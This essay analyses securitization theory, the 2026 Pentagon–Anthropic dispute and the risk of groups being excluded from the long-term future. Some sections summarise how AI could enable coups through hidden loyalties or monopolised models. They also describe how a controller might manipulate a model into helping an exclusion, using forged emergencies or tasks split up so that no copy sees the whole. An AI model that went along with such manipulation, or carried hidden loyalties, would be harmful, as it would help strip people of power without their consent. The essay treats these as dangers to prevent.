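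Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap a security dilemma. A state buys weapons to defend itself, its neighbour cannot tell that they are defensive and buys some too, and both end up less safe. In 1993 Barry Posen applied the idea to ethnic groups in collapsing states such as Yugoslavia. Once no government protected them, each group had to judge the others' intentions, often from memories of past wars, and each had a reason to strike first. Paul Roe later developed the concept of a societal security dilemma, in which the groups fear for their identities. In Romania after 1989, the Hungarian minority wanted more schools in its own language to preserve its culture. Many Romanians saw the demand as a step towards secession, and in March 1990 the tension led to deadly street fighting in a Transylvanian town.

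A simple game shows how the trap could work for shares of the future. The settlers and the Fallow movement each choose between sharing and trying to exclude the other. The numbers are invented, and each is the fraction of what a side values that it can expect to get.

| | The rival shares | The rival tries to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Try to exclude** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A side that excludes a rival willing to share gains slightly less than it would by sharing, because it uses resources on the fight and loses the benefits of trade. If each side knows the other will share, neither has a reason to do anything else. But each also knows that it will get nothing if it shares while the other attacks.

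If one side thinks the rival will try to exclude it with probability *p*, sharing is worth 0.8(1 − *p*) to that side, and trying to exclude the rival is worth 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*. Sharing is better only when *p* is below 0.25. For example, sharing is worth 0.72 and exclusion 0.66 when *p* is 10 per cent, but these values fall to 0.48 and 0.54 when *p* is 40 per cent.

A speaker who raises the settlers' estimate from 10 to 40 per cent can end the bargain. If the Fallow leaders hear the speech, they will raise their own estimate. Both sides then try to exclude each other, and each gets 0.3 instead of 0.8. The speaker can later point out that the rival attacked, as predicted.

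The speaker may also have been right from the start. If the true probability is 40 per cent, settlers who believe it is 10 per cent will share when they should not, and a warning helps them. Roe distinguished dilemmas in which two groups misread each other from conflicts in which their aims are incompatible. A successionist who would be content with one galaxy of AIs could strike a bargain with people who want to remain human, but one who thinks humans must not survive anywhere could not, and reassuring those people would only mislead them.

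The 25 per cent threshold also depends on how bad it is to lose. If a side that shared and was then excluded were guaranteed 0.2 instead of nothing, sharing would be the better choice up to a probability of 50 per cent. A guaranteed minimum could therefore sustain the bargain even among people who strongly distrusted each other, as long as the winner could not cancel it.

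## Have governments acted against AI developers because of their values?

The camps in the AI debate have little power to exclude one another, but governments have more. In 2026 the United States government twice attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good and that funds some AI safety work. In February and March it blacklisted Anthropic, justifying this partly by attacking effective altruism, and in September it attacked the movement directly. In both cases, officials described a moral outlook as a danger to the country, though the first dispute was about a military contract and the second about regulation, not shares of the long-term future.

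### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out a history that both sides mostly accept. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

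In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it disagreed. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide how Claude could be used.

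The military had good reasons to want it, because officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know that the tool will work, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call them in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

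On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats implied both that the company was a danger to national security and that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

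### From a contract to a creed

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was putting American lives and national security at risk. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military operations. He called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", directed the Pentagon to make the designation, and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

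The complaint about a veto concerns conduct, since any supplier that insisted on the same terms would have raised the same problem. Hegseth had already ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. The complaint about effective altruism is about beliefs that Anthropic's leaders may not hold. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, but that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

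The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behaviour to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals ruling in the government's favour, lists Claude's training among the company's restrictions on use. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. The judges cited the restrictions built into the model in support of the Pentagon's decision, and noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

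A buyer can worry about a model's values without thinking them bad. If Claude declined a task during a battle, the soldiers relying on it would be in danger whether it had refused on principle or because of a fault. The best-documented refusals came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It turned down some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

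### A four-page memo

Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment himself, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. In a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth's post, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later dropped this claim. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first.

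The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Large models are hard to inspect, so this is a reasonable worry about any of them. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It said a loss of trust set the company apart, which the memo attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

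Other actions by officials fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. A government may negotiate with a supplier it distrusts, especially if it wants the product, but it would not normally give sensitive work to a company it believed might sabotage its software.

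### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had made the designation under two statutes, which sent Anthropic to two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
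| Chance to respond | Too late | Fair |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. The California judge held that a company that argues openly over a contract is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority read that verb broadly. According to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that her colleagues' definition would cover turning a doorknob. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", decidedly favoured a narrower meaning. Her reading seems better suited to a law about security threats, because the broad one could cover most software companies, which control how their products work.

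The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the statutes do not account for that disagreement. The appeals majority relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the talks continued. The Pentagon acted only when he refused its final demand.

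The federal court for the Northern District of California relied on the same history. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. The judge therefore found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech.

The appeals majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the designation, but it explains less about why the Pentagon went so far. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could simply stop buying Claude. The government replied in the California case that this would not stop other contractors from supplying Claude to it. That is a fair point about weapons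 and intelligence systems, but it does not justify banning all business between Anthropic and anyone who works for the military.

The judge in the California case found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, but did not decide whether it had also discriminated against a viewpoint. Even this ruling, then, does not establish that officials punished Anthropic for its values. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

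On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

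### Did anyone have to believe it?

The posts of 27 February do not meet the Copenhagen School's strict standard for claiming an existential threat. Trump and Hegseth described a danger to soldiers' lives and to elected leaders' control of the armed forces, but neither man said that the country would cease to exist. The posts otherwise resemble a securitizing move, since the two men named an enemy and justified an immediate remedy on grounds of national security.

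Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic is the clearest case of rule-breaking, because the government's own lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. They also told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The judge had suspended the ban in March, along with Trump's order and one of the designations, but by then more than a hundred corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences. Whether the designations themselves broke any rule depends on which court is right.

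Federal agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic within hours, but they were obeying the president, so their actions are weak evidence that they thought the company dangerous. Many people with relevant expertise rejected that claim. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, an article for the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) called the allegations flimsy.

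The appeals judges were the most important audience, but they did not have to agree that Anthropic was a threat. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing military technology during a conflict. In September the majority held that balancing the dangers of restricted and unrestricted AI was a matter for the president and the secretary of war. Courts have good reasons to defer, since they know less about war than the military does. But deference also lets an official's claim about a threat take full legal effect without persuading anyone outside the government. Securitization theory requires an audience to accept the claim, which fits this case badly unless accepting the official's right to decide counts as accepting the claim.

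### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The September campaign began after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his posts about the resignation received 173 million views, and that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Shares in chip companies fell. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. Trump also told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

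A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Michael said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser who used to run the administration's AI policy, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to the movement. He has argued that its aim is global control of AI by bureaucrats.

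The administration's main reason was the race with China. An American safety law would not restrain a reckless Chinese developer, and if only American companies slowed down, their lead would shrink. People who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously can accept this, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did. An international slowdown would address this problem if each side could check that the other was complying, but Trump rejected that too.

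The race does not show that fears of a takeover are a hoax, and if those fears are justified, winning could be as dangerous as losing. People who want slower development may have weighed the two dangers differently, so the race does not show that they are disloyal. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also reports a financial motive for opposing a slowdown, the fear that it would sink a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies.

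In the theory's terms, Trump was mainly refusing a securitizing move. Safety advocates had declared that AI threatened human survival, and he told the public not to believe them. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes his administration as casting effective altruists as "the enemy", but the reported statements demanded no extraordinary measure against them. Hendrycks suggested in the same month that the government might block utilitarian insiders' influence, whereas the administration's slogans were closer to ordinary partisan attack. The slogans could make a later exclusion easier to justify, though nothing so far shows that they have.

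### The replies

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on the duty to help distant strangers helped inspire effective altruism, answered the movement's critics in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) wrote that the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities that expect to save over 340,000 lives. He added that its early warnings about disobedient AI had proved right, and cited recent hacks by AI agents.

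The charities are good evidence that effective altruists care about people, but they have no bearing on whether the movement's AI policies would help China. The hacks show that AI agents can do serious damage their developers did not intend, but this is well short of a takeover. Singer also used the article to attack Trump's cuts to foreign aid and to advise his administration on the midterm elections, so both sides were partisan. Not all critics of effective altruism support Trump. Futrelle, in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, mocked the president's conspiracy theory and then argued that the movement had worse faults than its fear of AI.

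Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts to find out who was spreading the attacks. He sorted them into nine lines of attack and found that all nine had surged after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds. He looked for accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his figures cannot show what share of all criticism came from those accounts. People with a common interest may also post similar things without coordinating. Johnston acknowledges that wealthy donors also pay for warnings about AI.

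Most of the public seems unpersuaded that the danger is a hoax. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The figure is weak evidence of how they see effective altruists, whom many had probably never heard of.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the Pentagon's slogan, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

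This is fairly strong evidence that the framing did not lead the government to exclude Anthropic across the board. A government that really regarded the company as an enemy of American principles would be very unlikely to invite it to make commitments alongside its competitors. The commitments also resemble what safety advocates had asked for, so the administration adopted some of the policy while ridiculing the people associated with it.

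The accord is much weaker evidence about effective altruists themselves. Companies signed it, and officials can welcome a company to the White House while quietly avoiding hiring or consulting people connected with the movement. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to sign, whatever it thought of the terms, because the appeals court had upheld its designation four days earlier. The accord did not lift that designation, which was still in force in mid-November.

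## Who must be persuaded if those who control AI need no public consent?

The appeals judges' deference in the Anthropic case is hard to classify because scholars disagree about who the audience of a threat claim is and what that audience has to do. Wertman and Kaunert (2022) put the audience first among the parts of securitization theory that still need development. The disagreement would matter more if advanced AI let its controllers act without the voters, officials and soldiers rulers must now persuade.

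### What counts as acceptance?

The Copenhagen School made audience acceptance the test of securitization but gave few ways to recognize it. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Wæver agrees that the term "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". One scholar suggested looking for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the claim of a threat.

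In 2005 Thierry Balzacq argued that Wæver's account gave the audience no role. If declaring a threat works like a wedding vow, saying the right words in the right setting is enough. Balzacq thought a speaker on security is more like a campaigner, who chooses words and timing to suit particular listeners and may fail because of what they already know and fear. Vuori (2011), in *How to Do Security with Words*, replies that Wæver always left success up to the audience. Vuori adds that speakers often want something other than belief. A government that warns people not to protest has succeeded if they stay at home, even if they think the warning is a lie.

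A claim may also have several audiences. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations about who may speak and what they may say. The chair of the Concord might show the public pictures of the ruined launch pad, talk to the delegates about alliances, and give the engineers a risk score. The chair's claim could succeed with one group and fail with another. *‘Securitization’ revisited* objects that Salter does not explain how the settings connect, and recommends looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement lets someone act.

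Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, compared the theory with 32 empirical studies and found that audiences helped shape both the description of the threat and the choice of policy, rather than only accepting or rejecting them. *Agents without agency*, which also draws on 32 studies, concludes that theorists have wrongly treated audiences as passive. But researchers have mostly studied successful securitizations, so this evidence may reveal little about audiences that a speaker could ignore.

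Floyd rejects the requirement that an audience approve. In her view, securitization succeeds when someone declares a threat, then acts differently and cites the threat as the reason. This definition is easier to apply, and it would cover a controller of AI who needed nobody's permission. But it does not distinguish a community that agrees to break its rules from a ruler who breaks them alone.

### A war and 27 bans

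Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can succeed without convincing everyone. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, distinguishes moral support, which the public can give by agreeing that something is a threat, from formal support, which parliament gives by approving extraordinary measures against it. He therefore divides securitization into two stages, identification and mobilization.

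The British public had heard about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction since the 1990s. On Vuori's reading of Roe, people accepted that Saddam Hussein was dangerous, but this did not persuade them to accept a war. Huge crowds marched against it, but Prime Minister Tony Blair won the House of Commons vote on 18 March 2003 by 412 to 149. *‘Securitization’ revisited* says more simply that Blair lacked the public's moral support. The two summaries differ because "support" can mean agreeing about the danger or about the remedy.

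Roe is right that the formal vote mattered more than opinion polls, but Parliament had this power partly because Blair gave it a vote. Under the royal prerogative, a British government could legally go to war without one. Some members of Parliament may also have voted out of party loyalty. Parliament examined the claim at length and voted for war, but it was wrong about the main evidence, as investigators later found no stockpiles of the weapons.

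Parliament has a more routine role when ministers ban terrorist organizations. In *‘I am somewhat puzzled’*, Jarvis and Legrand (2017) studied all 27 parliamentary debates between 2002 and 2014 on adding groups to the British list. Members asked why the government was acting now, which criteria it had used and how the process worked. Jarvis and Legrand argue that asking such questions is a way of taking part in security politics that does not fit the usual choice between consent and resistance.

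Although Parliament approved the bans, its questions obliged ministers to give reasons in public, which a banned group's lawyers or a later government could use. The Fallow movement would benefit if even one delegate asked the chair of the Concord how many people had joined the sabotage plot. But ministers answer awkward questions partly because Parliament could, in principle, vote no, and someone who needed no vote could decline to answer.

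### Threat claims where nobody votes

Vuori argues that even dictatorships have reason to make threat claims, although they can use force. A tyrant needs people to carry out orders, and keeping them obedient by force alone takes a lot of resources. So every government uses some persuasion, and danger is a persuasive reason to obey.

Vuori divides threat claims by purpose. They all begin with an assertion that something is in danger and a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. They differ in the next step and in their audience. His examples come from democracies and international bodies as well as from China.

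| Purpose | Next step | Audience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an issue on the agenda | Urge action | People able to act | Atomic scientists calling for international control of atomic energy, 1947 |
| Justify a future act | Request acceptance | Those who judge its legitimacy | President Bush, 12 September 2001 |
| Deter | Declare a threat | The alleged threat itself | UN Security Council on terrorism, 2001 |
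| Control | Require obedience | People under the speaker's authority | NATO invoking its mutual defence clause, 2001 |
| Justify a past act | Explain | Those who judge its legitimacy | Blair on Iraq, March 2004 |

Only some of these claims are requests for approval. A demand for obedience does not allow refusal, and a deterrent threat can work on people who reject the speaker's authority.

The events in Tiananmen Square in 1976 involved several of these purposes. That spring, crowds gathered to mourn Premier Zhou Enlai and to protest against the radical faction led by Mao Zedong's wife, Jiang Qing. The radicals first had to persuade Mao that this was a counter-revolution, because nothing could happen without his approval. Beijing's mayor then broadcast a warning to the people on the square before security forces moved in. Afterwards the party justified the suppression to the whole country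 and dismissed Deng Xiaoping, whom it blamed for the unrest.

The radicals regained control of the square, but few people believed their explanation. People stayed silent when investigators questioned them, and hid the poems they had copied down in the square. Mao died in September, and his successor had the leading radicals arrested in October. By November 1978 the party had declared the demonstrations "completely revolutionary", and Deng was on his way to becoming China's leader.

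Vuori attributes the failure partly to the wider struggle for power, so public disbelief did not bring down the radicals by itself, though it did make their defeat easier to accept. The more worrying part of the case for AI is that some security forces refused orders to clear the square, but this had no effect because others obeyed.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in seizing power. Some past attempts failed because people would not cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

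Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone carry out a coup. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone could hide such a loyalty in a system that others trust, and it might spread to later models and military equipment that the system helps build. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them.

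They present this as a danger to prevent, not a forecast. Software may be able to do an official's job long before robots can do a soldier's, and people who lose their jobs to loyal machines may notice what is happening. Rivals will also have AI. Human refusal is not very reliable either. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders went ahead.

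*AI-Enabled Coups* concerns power over a country, but its reasoning also applies to shares of the future. The chair of the Concord makes a speech because the delegates can vote against exclusion and the engineers can refuse to carry it out. If the chair needed neither group, he or she would have less reason to persuade them, and delegates or engineers who doubted the story could no longer protect the Fallow movement.

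### Who could still say no?

Those who control AI would probably still have to persuade some audiences at first, and the nearest is their own staff. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the board reinstated him within five days. The episode shows that a company could not survive without its researchers, but not that staff would restrain a chief executive, since they were defending one. Once AI does most of the research, a threat to resign will matter less. Employees could still leak what they know, but that would help only if someone outside could act on it.

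Coalition partners have more lasting power, as long as no member can act alone. They may also have mixed motives, because excluding a rival would increase their own shares but set a precedent that could later be used against them. Suppose one of the Concord's members holds 10 per cent of the total and would hold 12 per cent if the others agreed to strip the Fallow movement of its share. If the member thinks the vote creates a chance *q* that it will eventually lose everything, its expected share after the exclusion is 12(1 − *q*) per cent. Leaving aside any gains from further exclusions, it should refuse if *q* is more than one in six. The chair would therefore need to convince the partners both that the movement is dangerous and that its case is unique.

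Rival states are a different kind of audience, because the controllers need them to stay out of the way more than they need them to agree. In Vuori's terms, declaring that the Fallow movement threatens humanity could be a way to deter foreign governments from sheltering it. A nuclear-armed government that did not believe the claim could still make exclusion too dangerous to attempt. That protection would end if advanced AI overcame the government's nuclear deterrent, and a movement that no government cared about might never have had it.

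Chip suppliers can obstruct an AI project because there are so few of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. They could withhold new equipment and repairs, or their governments could order them to. But chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so a refusal would be most effective early, while the controllers were still building their lead.

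### The machine as an audience

The AI systems themselves might refuse to help. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives almost the same diagnosis as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, including Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to consider whether the power is being gained through a fair process, whether it remains subject to courts, elections or a free press, and whether the person seeking it is acting openly.

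These rules make Claude an audience in the theory's sense, because a claim about an emergency could affect its judgment of what is legitimate. A chair who wanted Claude's help might give it forged plans for sabotage and say there was no time to consult the delegates. Anthropic partly anticipates this by instructing Claude to treat being persuaded to help someone gain outsized power as a sign that it may have been manipulated. The rule is sensible because Claude often cannot check what people tell it, but it could also lead Claude to reject a true warning.

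OpenAI took a different approach in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life. This commitment is close to the problem of shares, but it concerns how others may use the company's products, and it would give little protection if OpenAI's own leaders wanted to exclude someone.

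An AI audience has weaknesses that a human one lacks. Copies of one model are likely to decide alike, so a chair who finds one successful argument may have persuaded them all, whereas soldiers decide individually and a few refusals may encourage more. The chair could also divide the work into small tasks so that no copy sees the exclusion as a whole. A company can retrain a model that refuses, or build another without the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialized one. Even where it applies, Claude may decline to help but should not resist being retrained or shut down.

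That last limit is justified, because an AI that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate could be catastrophic if its judgment was poor. But the limit also makes the refusal last only as long as those who control the model want it to. Outsiders would need to check that a developer had not removed the rule, including from the versions it uses internally or sells to armies. A government could also portray an AI's ability to refuse as a threat in itself, much as the Pentagon's lawyers did with Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour.

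### Is it still securitization?

If these audiences disappeared, one might conclude that the theory no longer applied. The best evidence for this would be an exclusion that the controllers carried out without giving a reason, or carried out unchanged after everyone had rejected their reason. Exclusion through an unexplained eligibility test would also be evidence, although the Paris School would still count it as a security practice. But under Floyd's definition, a declared threat followed by action would still be a securitization even if nobody else had accepted it.

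Alternatively, the theory might apply to a smaller audience. The controllers would then adapt their claims to particular people, such as engineers or coalition partners, and would delay, compromise or give up when those people objected. Private briefings would be better evidence than public speeches. Xi Jinping's leaked speeches on Xinjiang were meant only for officials, so a large securitization can already have a small audience. This reading would be less plausible if the listeners knew that the decision had been made and that disagreeing would only get them punished.

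The remaining possibility is that the controllers would be justifying themselves to themselves. Vuori mentions that rulers need some legitimacy in their own eyes. People about to deny thirty million others any part of the future might want to think of themselves as protectors. Diaries or private conversations that repeated the claim when they had nothing to gain from a listener would support this explanation. It would be stronger still if the controllers had avoided evidence that might prove them wrong. If they instead looked for such evidence and changed their plans when they found it, they would be acting as a final audience for the claim, judging it by their own conscience.

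Those who control AI seem most likely to need the consent of a smaller audience for as long as people build the chips, run the companies and command the armies. That audience could shrink gradually, until the controllers no longer needed to persuade their partners and gave speeches only out of habit. An outsider would find it hard to tell when this had happened, because the speeches might sound the same. The clearest sign would be whether a refusal had any effect. If the engineers objected and the exclusion stopped, the controllers still had to persuade them.

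### People who cannot answer

The people whom a speaker calls dangerous may be unable to reply. In 2000 Lene Hansen criticized the Copenhagen School for overlooking people who cannot safely speak about their own insecurity. Her example was women in Pakistan at risk of honour killing. A woman who says publicly that her family may kill her could provoke the attack. If she stays silent, a scholar who studies only public claims about security might conclude that there was no problem.

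Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, extends the argument to colonized and marginalized people. She describes several ways of silencing them, including preventing them from speaking and refusing to treat their words as a security claim. She also warns that others then try to speak for them. This makes the problem hard to solve, because a scholar who points out someone's silence has to say what that person would have wanted to say.

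In the Concord, a Fallow adherent who denied being dangerous might have to do so through the same AI systems that had flagged the movement. If the filter counted the denial as more anti-settlement writing, protesting would raise the movement's risk score. Many adherents would sensibly keep quiet, and the chair could present their silence as consent. A count of complaints would then not show how many people objected. The delegates would need to hear from adherents through a channel the accusers did not control, such as interviews by an outside body that kept no names.

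Most people who would ever live under the Concord's decision, and perhaps most future followers of the Fallow movement, would be born after the vote, so nobody can ask them what they want. A government can appoint someone to argue for them, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner. A commissioner can object when ministers ignore the long term, but cannot know whether people in a thousand years will want cities around other stars or want those stars left empty. The settlers could claim to speak for everyone who might live in those cities, and the Fallow delegates for everyone who might regret them. A commissioner could still ask the Concord to leave some of the stars unassigned until more of those people had been born and could vote.

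## Are some value systems dangerous enough to deserve the label?

Most adherents of the Fallow movement only want to leave the stars alone, but some real movements have wanted something much worse. The Nazis murdered six million Jews because of what they believed about Jews, and no division of territory could have satisfied both the killers and their victims. If a movement like that asked for a share of the future, it would be reasonable to call its values dangerous.

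### Three marks of fanaticism

David Althaus and his co-authors make the fullest case that some value systems are dangerous enough to be called existential threats, in a 2026 essay on long-term risks from ideological fanaticism. They identify three marks of a fanatic: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including mass killing. Each mark is a matter of degree, and the worst danger requires all three. A Nazi with doubts might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence might hate people all his life without hurting anyone. Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

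Fanatics are also bad bargaining partners. They may regard any compromise as a betrayal of something sacred, which no compensation can make up for. Their threats are easier to believe than their promises, because someone who thinks you deserve to die has little reason to keep his word to you. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin in 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

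Althaus contrasts such people with those who are merely selfish in an earlier statement of the idea, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Suppose a selfish developer trains AIs by a method that makes them suffer. Altruists could pay the developer to use a slightly less efficient method that causes less suffering. They would find it much harder to make this deal with someone who thought the AIs ought to suffer.

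### One per cent of the universe

Althaus and his co-authors think fanatics will probably lose any contest for control of the whole future. They count only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. They worry more that fanatics might keep a small part of the future permanently. Several powers could develop advanced AI at about the same time, and defence might be much easier than attack in space. AI could also help a fanatical regime lock in its rule.

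The reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, so even 1 per cent of it would be tens of millions. If the rulers of that territory wanted to punish their enemies forever, they could cause more suffering than in all of human history.

A survey of 3,082 adults in six countries asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people. The analysis kept the 1,084 respondents who passed quality checks and counted those who agreed and also said, in separate answers, that the suffering should last forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all these conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

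The authors acknowledge that respondents may have been expressing disgust at evil people rather than a considered wish to create hell. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only 10.5 per cent gave consistent answers to the other questions, and just 13 per cent of the original sample passed the checks. Still, even a rare wish of this kind matters if one person might someday control a galaxy.

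Althaus and his co-authors nevertheless warn against trying to disempower fanatics at all costs, because such absolutism would itself risk conflict. They add that many fanatics can reform and that nobody should treat them as irredeemably evil. This caution follows from their own definition, since someone who was certain that a group was irredeemable and accepted any means of stopping it would have all three marks of a fanatic.

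### Counting the dead

The historical argument starts with the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight, including the Holocaust and Stalin's and Mao's killings. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. The argument also covers all events with more than 500,000 deaths, which killed 253 million people in total. It attributes 174 million of these deaths, or 69 per cent, to fanatical actors, 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones, and less than 3 per cent to democracies.

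These figures depend on what counts as intentional. They exclude famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Fanatics would still be responsible for a majority if these deaths were added. Their share would fall from 69 to about 56 per cent if none of the famines were counted as fanatical, or to about 66 per cent if Mao's were, which the authors think would be fair.

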